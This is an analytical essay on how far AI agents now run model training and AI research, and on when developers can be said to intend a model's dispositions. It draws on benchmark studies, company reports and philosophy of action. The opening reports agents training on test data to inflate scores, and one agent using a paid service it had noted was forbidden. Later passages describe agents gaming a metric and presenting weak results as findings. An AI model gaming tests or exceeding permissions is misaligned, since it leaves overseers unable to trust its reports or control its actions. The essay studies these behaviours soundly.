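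Several agents broke the rules. In an extended set of runs, a language model acting as judge flagged 23 cases of contamination by five agents. MiniMax M2.5 used all 448 questions of the science test as training data, repeated ten times. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, also had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into the training data and changed the function names. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in a session that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service, but it did so more than four hours later, after several failed runs. By then, the restriction had probably dropped out of the text the model could read.

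The same agent often trained on the function-calling test data in runs with three of the four base models, partly because the data sat in a subset labelled "train". Rank and colleagues give flagged runs the base model's score, so the 89 per cent should come from a run that passed the check. They acknowledge that the judge can miss violations.

### Keeping to the first strategy

An average score doesn't reveal whether an agent chose a good approach or made the best of a poor one. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, separated the two by examining 1,338 PostTrainBench sessions. They define a strategy as a combination of training algorithm, source of data and sequence of stages. Everything else, such as the learning rate, the data format and bug fixes, counts as execution. If an agent stays with its initial strategy *s*₁, its shortfall has two parts:

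$$V^{*}-V=\big[V^{*}-V^{*}(s_1)\big]+\big[V^{*}(s_1)-V\big]$$

*V* is the agent's best score, *V\*(s₁)* is the best score possible with the agent's strategy, and *V\** is the best score possible with any strategy. If these are 60, 65 and 80, the agent is 20 points short of the best possible score. Better tuning can recover at most 5 of those points, and the other 15 require a change of strategy.

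The agents rarely changed strategy, doing so in 74 (2.1 per cent) of 3,557 transitions from one training run to the next. Even on competition mathematics, where final scores stayed close to zero, no agent changed strategy in more than 10.6 per cent of transitions. The initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began with fine-tuning that adjusts all of a model's weights, while Codex CLI usually began with a kind that trains only a small number of them and needs less computing power. This difference held for every combination of benchmark and base model.

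An engineer with ten hours might also settle on one method and refine it, so the 2.1 per cent alone doesn't show that the agents were too stubborn. Lim and colleagues therefore tested what would make an agent switch, using Claude Opus 4.6 on three of the benchmarks. They gave it an experiment journal, a library of training know-how and a second agent that examined checkpoints and made suggestions. With this help, the agent closed 75.1 per cent of the gap to the official model, up from 48.6. It adopted all 22 suggestions about execution but none of the 21 about strategy. On the programming task, it wrote a script for reinforcement learning, as the second agent had repeatedly advised, but never ran it.

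Human guidance before training changed the agent's initial strategy, but the agent then stuck to the new one. Guidance in the middle of a run had more effect. For each benchmark, the researchers copied a partly finished session and told the agent in the copy to switch to a specific alternative strategy. With the same time remaining, the copy beat the original on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. When the researchers only asked the agent to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it reaffirmed its current strategy every time.

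So the person contributed the alternative as well as the prompt to stop and think. The experiment is small, with one session per benchmark, and the researchers chose both when to intervene and the new strategy. It shows that a better option was available in those sessions, but not how often a person watching live would spot one. Newer models may behave differently, but in preliminary runs Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 were less reliable than Opus 4.6, because their results varied widely or they trained on test data.

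### Choosing data and changing rewards

Other recent systems delegate particular parts of the strategy to agents. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents selected training data for mathematics, programming, finance, medicine and science over five rounds. After each round, an agent saw the model's results on one set of tests, while the researchers kept a second set hidden to measure the model's actual improvement. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, improved the hidden scores by 2.3 points on average. In seven of nine configurations, the visible scores peaked before the final round.

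The average hides trade-offs between subjects. With one base model, Claude Code's best round raised programming from 65.0 to 71.9 per cent and medicine from 39.4 to 43.7, while mathematics fell from 65.3 to 61.0. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the model is for. Wang and colleagues weighted the five subjects equally for the benchmark, but a company would have to decide how much each subject matters for its own product.

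Each agent also tended to favor particular datasets. The researchers measured the overlap between two selections as the number of datasets in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.24 for two runs of the same agent and 0.07 for different agents. A developer who picks an agent therefore also gets some of its habits, probably without knowing what they are.

In *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), agents intervene while a model is still training. Four agents monitor the run. When they detect a fault or a plateau, three others diagnose it separately, criticise one another's proposals, rank them and vote. A coordinating agent decides whether to apply the winning change, either immediately or by restarting from a checkpoint. In one experiment, the system trained a coding model for 14.7 days and recovered from 11 failures. The share of software tasks the model solved at the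 first attempt rose from 52.29 to 65.13 per cent.

The agents may change the rewards, the loss and the selection of data, while researchers control the objectives, the evaluation, access to further data and the budget for later stages. In the sycophancy case at OpenAI, staff chose the reward signals themselves, but here a developer may have approved only the overall task while an agent rewrote the reward that shapes the model's behaviour. The records at least preserve each intervention, its intended effect and any disagreement among the agents.

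In one AutoRL run, the agents made 131 initial proposals, which led to 20 deployed changes. All 20 refined the existing method. Three proposals would have redesigned the learning rule, but none was deployed. Lim and colleagues obtained a similar result, although AutoRL assigns one agent specifically to look for alternative mechanisms.

### A research problem with a score

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has tested agents on a research problem in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. The problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, is how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to teach it. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The metric is the performance gap recovered:

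$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{teacher's score}}{\text{student's full potential}-\text{teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher scores 60 and the student could reach 80 with ideal training, a student that reaches 70 has a PGR of 0.5.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that two of its researchers spent seven days working on four of the most promising existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Its AI agents then recovered 97 per cent after five more days. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic used nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6. They had a shared forum and deliberately vague starting directions, but otherwise worked by themselves.

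The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, so the comparison is between results achieved with unequal effort. The agents also found ways to raise the score that Anthropic had not anticipated and did not want. The winning method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to a larger system, its production model Claude Sonnet, according to gentic.news.

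Anthropic's staff chose the problem, the two models and the metric. The agents had wide freedom to choose their strategy but could not change the goal. Anthropic concludes that, for problems like this, the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. That leaves people with fewer decisions, each of which matters more.

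In an August follow-up that dealt more directly with models' dispositions, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy. The report (Anthropic, 2026) covers ten such failures. The best method for reducing deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and it outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. The trained model also behaved better in a separate audit with longer conversations. This is stronger evidence of transfer than the April project's. People decided that deception was undesirable and chose the tests for it, and the agents worked out how to train models against it.

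### Research without a score

Many research questions don't come with a metric. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that covers the whole process from idea to finished paper. A user names a subfield of machine learning, and the system generates hypotheses, discards those too similar to published work, runs experiments, writes up the results and reviews its own paper. It comes closer than the other systems to choosing a goal, since it selects which hypothesis within the subfield to study.

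The researchers submitted three of the system's papers to a conference workshop that accepted 70 per cent of submissions. Reviewers knew that some papers came from AI but not which ones. One paper scored 6.33, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The researchers had set the broad theme and picked the most promising outputs at each stage, but they did not alter the papers. Lu and colleagues argue that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, but among many others and at greater total cost. That is true, but people still chose which papers to submit, and that choice is part of research.

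Passing peer review is also an unreliable measure, because reviewers often disagree and developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. In August, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a different test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

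The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial research directions closely resembled those of the human authors. But they tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Each agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

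The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. Many of the criticisms matched ones the human authors later made. The experiments needed redesigning, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had answered the same question themselves in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

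## How much of the outer loop people still hold

Anthropic's staff did very little of the work in its project on weak-to-strong supervision, but they chose the problem, the models and the metric, and those choices may have determined much of the result. The human share of the project therefore depends on whether one counts the work done or the influence on the result.

The human share of the outer loop can differ widely depending on whether it is measured by labour, decisions or influence. The labour measure is the fraction of the working time that people put in, and the decision measure is the fraction of the choices that they make. Influence is how much the final model would have differed if people had chosen differently.

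### Ten choices out of a thousand

Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours and involves 1,000 choices, each between two options. People work 50 of the hours (5 per cent) and make 10 of the choices (1 per cent), and agents do the rest. At the end, the team scores the model on a test marked out of 300.

The people's choices are large ones, such as which base model to start from. Each of them moves the score 3 points up or down from a midpoint of 150. Each of the agents' 990 choices moves it by only 0.1. If *x* and *y* stand for the choices and equal +1 for the better option and −1 for the worse, the score is

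$$S=150+\sum_{i=1}^{10}3x_i+\sum_{j=1}^{990}0.1\,y_j$$

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much the score would differ between repetitions of the project. If every choice were an independent coin toss, the people's 10 choices would contribute 10 × 3² = 90 to the variance, and the agents' 990 choices would contribute 990 × 0.1² = 9.9. People would account for 90 per cent of the variance while making 1 per cent of the choices.

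But this result depends on the coin tosses, which make the agents' many small effects mostly cancel out. Agents that always pick the better option add 99 points to the midpoint, while people who always pick the better option add 30. People therefore have more influence when it is measured by the effect of single choices, but agents have more when it is measured by what the project would lose if a party chose at random.

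Decisions are hard to count, since a learning-rate schedule could be one decision or ten thousand. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that no single metric is enough and propose that companies track several together, including how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to capital, and how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions. Tracking only high-stakes decisions partly avoids the counting problem, but someone has to judge beforehand which decisions qualify.

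### Which choices mattered in 10,469 experiments

Xiaoyi Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, measured the effect of different choices in a real search. For 27 days, two agents, one running Claude Opus and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro, designed models to recognise collisions in dashcam videos. They could combine six backbones (pretrained networks that turn each frame into numbers), five encoders (which track how those numbers change over time), and various losses and training settings. This gave 108,000 combinations, not counting continuous settings such as weight decay. In each cycle, an agent read a leaderboard and a list of recent failures, then proposed three to five configurations. A conventional program generated variants of the promising ones.

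To separate architecture from hyperparameters, Li grouped the runs by their combination of backbone and encoder and calculated

$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar y_g-\bar y)^2}{\sum_g\sum_{i\in g}(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here *yᵢ* is the score of one run, *ȳ* the average score of all runs, and *ȳ_g* the average score of the *n_g* runs in group *g*. If all runs with the same architecture scored the same, η² would be 1. In 838 runs it was 0.94, so architecture explained 94 per cent of the variance in performance. The other 6 per cent came from differences between runs with the same architecture, which Li attributes to hyperparameters.

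The 94 per cent figure applies only to this set of runs. When Li took ten runs from each group, so that popular architectures no longer dominated, the share fell to 50 per cent. It was 79 per cent over the whole campaign and 75 per cent on a second collision dataset, where Li had only 31 runs and a different backbone performed best. Architecture mattered a good deal each time, but there is no fixed ratio to apply to other projects.

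It is also hard to say whose influence the 94 per cent represents, because a person supplied most of the options and the agents chose among them. The winning backbone, V-JEPA 2, was on the list from the start, but the agents took about ten days to try it. They then concentrated on it and paired it with an encoder called Zipformer, a combination that, according to Li, no human had proposed. They later joined the features of three backbones, an approach that wasn't among the original options, and the best of these models ranked tenth.

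The agents' contribution looks smaller when compared with random search. Li also ran configurations drawn at random from the same space, and after 50 experiments the agents' best score was about 0.02 higher than the best random one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of architecture mattered a lot in these experiments, but having an agent choose it rather than choosing at random gave a modest improvement over those 50 runs.

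People also fixed four bugs in the system. Before the fixes, the agents kept proposing settings without knowing that the code ignored some of them. For instance, it averaged the frames in a fixed way even when the configuration specified another. As people fixed the bugs over three days, the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.925. Two of the bugs were in the evaluation, so part of the rise came from better measurement rather than a better model. Still, Li concludes that bug fixes drove most of the improvement over the full campaign. The decomposition's 94 per cent comes only from runs after the last fix, so it leaves out this human contribution. It also leaves out the task, the metric and the original dataset, because a choice that never varies within the sample cannot explain any of the variance.

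### Performance and dispositions can depend on different choices

Li's scores measure how reliably a model ranks collision videos above the others. For a language model with dispositions, a breakdown of test scores could be seriously misleading. Take four invented runs that combine two architectures with two mixes of reward signals:

| Architecture | Reward mix | Test score | Sycophantic replies |
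|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 60 | 5% |
| A | 2 | 60 | 25% |
| B | 1 | 80 | 5% |
| B | 2 | 80 | 25% |

Architecture explains all of the variance in the test score but none in sycophancy. If a person chose the architecture and an agent chose the reward mix, only the person would influence the test score, and the agent would decide how much the model flatters its users. Something similar happened by accident during work on SmolLM3, when a bug that deleted system messages changed the model's behavior but not its test scores.

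To measure how much of a model's disposition comes from human choices, researchers would have to test for that disposition in every run and include runs in which the human choices also varied. The figures that AI companies publish about their own research measure other things, mostly labour.

### Agent hours at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures the running time of the company's coding agents in eight-hour workdays. Before June, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, so people accounted for about a quarter of the combined hours. An hour of an agent's running time isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work, though, because agents can spend it on failed attempts and many researchers run four or more at once.

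OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. It used a taxonomy from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, which divides AI research and development into six phases:

1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training and evaluations, and operate the hardware.
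5. Analyse experiments, models and outside work.
6. Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

The agents' output grew in every category between January and August. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and run monitoring then grew notably. Some teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments reported falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. High-level planning, however, remained a very small share of the agents' output.

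This suggests that people still did most of the deciding, but OpenAI counted tokens, which are a poor measure of decision-making. A decision to abandon a project takes a sentence, while the code for one experiment can take thousands of tokens. An agent that writes a training script also decides many details that nobody would classify as planning.

Human interventions are more direct evidence. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be correcting a file name or changing the whole approach. How often people intervene is a poor guide to their influence, which can be large. In the study of agents that kept to their first strategy, a single instruction to switch raised one score by 17 points.

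OpenAI published newer figures in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46 per cent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the gain may come from choosing tasks better suited to agents. Success depended heavily on the type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in serving models.

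The success rate on delegated tasks covers only work that a researcher already thought worth doing and chose to delegate. If she keeps the hardest problems for herself, the rate doesn't fall. Even from a rate of 100 per cent, we couldn't tell whether people choose every research question or very few.

### Code and detours at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Engineers still direct and review the work, and review has become a bottleneck.

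A later estimate comes closer to counting decisions. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic calculated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The calculation relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Even so, the gap between this figure and the 80 per cent from three months earlier gives some idea of how much the result depends on whether one measures who typed the code or who ran the task.

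Anthropic also tried to test research judgement. It looked through sessions from January to March in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher chose a direction that led the work astray before it recovered. Various Claude models, given only the session up to that point, proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

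Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so even a mediocre alternative had a good chance of winning. The company acknowledges this and offers the test as a way to compare models over time. In 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

The two results allow a rough calculation. Let *q* be the fraction of research moments that resemble the detours, and suppose that the rest resemble the strong moves. The model beats the researcher more than half the time only if

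$$0.64q+0.20(1-q)>0.5$$

which requires *q* to be above 0.68. Researchers would have to be heading into a detour at more than two thirds of their decision points, which seems unlikely for experienced staff. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence of improvement than either number is of parity. And both sets of moments come from inside an investigation that a person had already decided to start.

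### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving because of AI. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's analysis of scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR concludes that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the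 acceleration.

That 80 per cent is the share of the acceleration attributed to AI, not AI's share of the research. The pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and 80 per cent of that 0.9 increase is 0.72. On these central estimates, progress would continue at about 1.18 times the old rate without the additional help from AI. A little over a third of the current pace then depends on that help, and the rest on people, computing power and whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025.

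The attribution is also in dispute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the compute used for experiments matters too. He uses a model in which

$$\text{progress}\propto \text{labour}^{0.55}\times\text{compute}^{0.45}$$

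with labour including the work of AI. If AI doubles the effective labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. It doubles only if the laboratory doubles its compute for experiments as well. Tadepalli thinks that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have had a strong incentive to buy more compute, and that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. One could reply that the extra compute is then an indirect effect of AI. His point stands that more agents could not have produced the same result without it.

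Outsiders can't easily determine how much of the outer loop people still hold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

Staff surveys provide only limited evidence. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) objected to the small sample and framing of an earlier survey at the company, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

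### Whether research judgement stays human

In all the published figures, agents have taken over far more of the execution than of the choice of direction. People disagree about whether this will last.

On one view, choosing problems is the part of research that matters most, and it will remain with people. There is support for this in what OpenAI's researchers told the company. They criticised the agents' research judgement, and they credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviews covered. Anthropic likewise found large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. If these gaps persist, they also limit how much the rest of the automation can achieve. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up when a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster:

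$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Suppose people need 10 per cent of a project's time to set its direction, and agents do everything else ten times faster. The project then runs about 5.3 times faster, and setting the direction takes up more than half of the new total time. However fast the agents become, the overall speed-up can't exceed tenfold. Human judgement becomes the scarce input, and each decision directs more work than before.

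The opposing view is that research judgement is another skill that models lack at first and later acquire. Anthropic compares it to explaining why a joke is funny, which models also used to do badly. The improvement on the detour test is early evidence for this view. Chan and colleagues cite another experiment, in which AI systems in some cases outperformed human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks. OpenAI's staff had credited people with the ideas behind an earlier model, but they said that the company's coding agent, Codex, helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

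Anthropic adds that the field may not need much inspiration. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling things up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, agents with mediocre judgement could still do most of the work that advances the field. This is plausible for the short term, but it leaves open whether agents could produce an idea on the scale of the transformer.

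In *The Computational Support of Scientific Discovery* (2000), Pat Langley, who built some of the early discovery programs, reviewed cases in which software had contributed to new scientific results. He identified five ways people shaped what the programs found: they formulated the problem, chose how to represent it, prepared the data, adjusted the algorithm, and filtered and interpreted the output. Langley recommended this involvement as the best way to use the programs, although critics had treated it as a weakness.

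Agents now do much of the last four. In PostTrainBench they prepared the data themselves, and in AutoRL they rewrote the rewards and diagnosed the results. The list of things only a person could do has been shrinking for 25 years, which favours the second view. Formulating the problem has changed least. Even The AI Scientist, which picks its own hypotheses, starts from a subfield the user names.

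Part of the disagreement comes from treating the choice of a problem as a single ability, when it has two parts. The first is predicting which line of work will succeed. Models can in principle learn to do this from the outcomes of predictions, though these may take months to arrive and be hard to score. The second is deciding which results are worth having, and a record of successful predictions doesn't give a person or a machine the authority to decide that.

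OpenAI says that its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. They could keep that authority long after agents become better than they are at predicting which ideas will work. They could also gradually come to approve whatever the agents recommend. They would then make as many decisions as before, but with little effect on the resulting models.

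## When a disposition counts as intended, and by whom

A developer who approves an agent's recommendation has made a decision, but she hasn't necessarily intended everything the resulting model does. Whether she intended a particular disposition depends on what she was aiming at and how the disposition came about. Philosophers of action have studied both questions since the 1950s, mostly with examples about pumping water, climbing and shooting. Their theories apply fairly well to training, even though the results in those examples usually follow within minutes and a training decision can take months of computation to have its effects.

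### One action under several descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a person's reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person can truthfully answer "I did not know I was doing that". Since one action has many true descriptions, someone may know what she is doing under one description but not under another.

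Anscombe's main example is a man who pumps water into the tank of a house. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention*, a page from a university philosophy course, quotes her set-up, in which somebody has contaminated the source with a deadly poison whose effects people notice only when it is too late to cure them. The man moves his arm, works the pump, fills the tank and poisons the household, all with the same movement. If he wants the people dead, each of these descriptions gives the intention behind the one before it.

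In *Freedom to Act* (1973), the philosopher Donald Davidson gives the example of a customer at a Paris newsstand who puts down a coin to pay, not realizing that it is a drachma instead of a franc. He puts down a coin intentionally and a drachma unintentionally, although they are the same object.

Hugging Face's staff were in a similar position when they intentionally trained an earlier SmolLM model on a dataset heavily weighted towards science. This also taught the model to answer "How are you?" with equations, which they did not intend. It makes little sense to ask whether developers intended a model's behaviour without saying which behaviour, and under what description.

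Anscombe also compares a shopper's list with the list that a detective makes while following him. If the shopper's basket doesn't match his own list, he has bought the wrong things, but if it doesn't match the detective's, the detective has written down the wrong things. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, calls this a difference in "direction of fit". A specification resembles the shopper's list, and a report on how the finished model behaves resembles the detective's. A company that rewrites its specification to match the finished model's behavior has turned it into a report, and the new text is no evidence of what anyone intended during training.

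### The right result by the wrong route

A person can want a result and cause it without bringing it about intentionally. Davidson imagines a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and who knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire caused what he wanted, but he never chose to let go. In another example, which Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses widely, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death.

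Davidson held that a person's beliefs and desires must cause an intentional action "in the right way", but he despaired of spelling out what that meant. He considers David Armstrong's proposal that events must roughly follow the person's practical reasoning. The gunman had reasoned that the trigger would fire the gun, the bullet would hit the man and the wound would kill him, but his reasoning did not include the pigs. Davidson doubts that the proposal can deal with the climber, because there the chain goes wrong inside the person, between wanting and acting.

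Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, sorts the cases by this difference. The gunman acted intentionally when he fired at the victim, whereas the climber performed no action. Keil also sees a problem with the natural suggestion that a result must come about as planned to count as intended. Every course of events departs slightly from the plan, and no plan specifies every detail, so an accident often contradicts no particular part of it.

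Developers plan training at a coarse level, even though nobody plans the path that billions of weights will take, so this problem is less severe for machine learning than it looks. Suppose a team trains a model on conversations in which an assistant admits its mistakes, expecting the examples to make the model more likely to do the same in new conversations. If the examples have this effect, the disposition arose as the team planned, at the level of detail the team had in mind. It did not arise as planned if the model instead admits mistakes because a corrupted file taught it to apologise for everything.

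### Plans and side effects

*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) treats intentions as parts of the plans people use to coordinate their activities over time and with one another. This distinguishes intentions from desires. A person can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, but intending both would be irrational because they can't fit into one workable plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Bratman's later work adds that plans are usually partial. People settle on an end, fill in the means as circumstances change, and tend not to reconsider what they have settled.

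On the planning view, one sign that someone intends an outcome, rather than merely expecting it as a side effect, is that they think about how to bring it about. Bratman describes a runner who intends to run a marathon and believes that doing so will wear down his sneakers. He doesn't intend to wear them down, and he never thinks about how to do it. But if he intends to be at the track by nine, he works out how to get there.

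A well-known pair of examples applies the distinction to war. In Bratman's description, reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Strategic Bomber attacks a plant and Terror Bomber attacks a school. Both know that children will die, and both missions weaken the enemy equally. The deaths are a means for Terror Bomber but an expected side effect for Strategic Bomber.

Two AI companies could differ in the same way and release identical models. One adds users' ratings to its reward signals because it wants helpful answers, and accepts that the model will flatter people somewhat more. The other adds the ratings to make the model flatter people more, because it has found that flattery keeps them talking for longer. If the flattery failed to appear, the first company would be pleased and the second would adjust the training. An outsider couldn't tell from the models which company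 was which, and would need to see the planning documents or watch what each company did when the flattery went away.

### Control and luck

Alfred Mele and Paul Moser (1994) analyse intentional action in detail, and Shepherd quotes their analysis in full and partly disputes it in *The Shape of Agency* (2021). On their account, a person who does something intentionally must follow a plan. Either the actual process must be close to the one her evidence pointed to, or the result must come from a reliable skill. Her route must also be reliable, and its reliability must depend on her control.

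In one of their examples, an usher named Ann gives blue slips to men and red slips to women, taking them from separate pockets without looking. One slip in the blue pocket is really white litmus paper, which turns blue when a man called Harry touches it, so he gets the right colour by coincidence.

In another example, a man called Mike wins $20 unless he throws two sixes, so his chance of winning is 35 in 36, or about 97 per cent. He throws a seven. Mele and Moser hold that he didn't intentionally throw a winning roll, because he had no control over which sides landed face up. Shepherd disagrees. He imagines a basketball player who makes 92 per cent of his free throws but sometimes misses even when he has done everything he can. Most intentional action has some part that the person can't influence, and Shepherd thinks reliability is the most we can ask for.

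Random search closely resembles Mike's dice. With enough draws, it is almost certain to find one of the better settings in its search space, although the program has no influence over which draw that will be. Mele and Moser's reasoning suggests that the discovery is reliable luck, while on Shepherd's view the team made it intentionally by following a good plan.

When it comes to dispositions, the dispute matters less than what exactly the procedure makes reliable. Suppose a team wants a model that admits when it is unsure, and that one in four high-scoring runs produces such a model. If the team keeps the top scorer without checking, it has a 25 per cent chance of getting what it wants, and success would be luck on either view. If it carries out 20 high-scoring runs, tests each for the disposition and keeps one that has it, then, assuming the runs are independent, its chance of success is

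$$1-0.75^{20}\approx 0.997$$

The result of each run depends on chance as much as before, but the team now chooses which model to keep. Unlike Mike, the team can in effect keep throwing until it likes the result. A disposition may therefore arise by chance in one run and still be in the released model because the team intended it.

### Three conditions and four cases

Put together, these theories suggest that developers intended a disposition if three things are true:

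1. They aimed at it, under some description that covers the behaviour in question.
2. Their plan explains why the model has it, along roughly the route they expected.
3. Their choices made it much more likely than chance would have.

The first condition refers to aiming because Bratman showed that people can do something intentionally without strictly intending it. He imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand. Hitting either target earns a reward, but the machines make it impossible to hit both. If he hits the first target through skill, he does so intentionally. But he can't rationally intend to hit both, and his attitude to the two is the same, so he doesn't strictly intend to hit either, although he is trying to hit each. A team that trains a terse model and a chatty one, planning to release whichever works, is in the same position.

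A disposition can count as intended even if developers were not confident that they would produce it. Davidson describes a typist who tries to make ten carbon copies but doubts that the last will be legible. If it is legible because of the typist's skill, the typist made all ten copies intentionally.

| Disposition | Aimed at | Explained by the plan | More than luck | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
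| Written down and trained for | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreseen and tolerated | No | As a by-product | Yes | No |
| Foreseen by nobody | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| Wanted, but produced by accident | Yes | No | No | No |

The first case is easy, provided that the written aim affects the training. For example, the SmolLM3 team added longer conversations to keep the model reasoning after the first turn. If that data is why the finished model keeps reasoning, the team intended it to do so. Anscombe observes that nobody can do one thing in order to achieve another while accepting that it won't achieve it. By the same logic, a line in a specification is weak evidence of an aim if the people who wrote it know that nothing in the data, the rewards or the tests serves that aim.

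In a company, one person often writes that line and another sets the rewards. We can still say the company intended the disposition if the first person's aim guided the second person's work. If the work merely happened to match the aim, the result is closer to Ann's litmus paper.

Philosophers disagree about dispositions that someone foresees and tolerates. Suppose the man at the pump knows about the poison but doesn't care, and says he was only doing his job. Anscombe notes that this answer gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so it isn't one of the answers she uses to define intentional action. She then asks whether a man can settle what he intends just by saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that he poisons the household intentionally without intending to. Bratman would allow something similar for the runner if the sneakers were a family heirloom and he noticed the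 damage as he ran.

Mele and Moser consider a sniper who knows that his shot will alert the enemy. They call the alerting "nonintentional", a category between intentional and unintentional. Shepherd says only that the sniper knowingly caused it, and adds that we can blame people for what they knowingly cause. Some of this disagreement may reflect moral considerations more than the structure of the cases. Nadelhoffer (2004), in *The Butler problem revisited*, points to growing evidence, including experiments by Joshua Knobe, that such considerations affect whether people call an action intentional.

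None of these positions counts the tolerated effect as one of the person's aims, so we can say the developers didn't intend it, but that doesn't excuse them. God and the Good Life suggests asking whether people knew, or should have known, that a given description of what they were doing was true.

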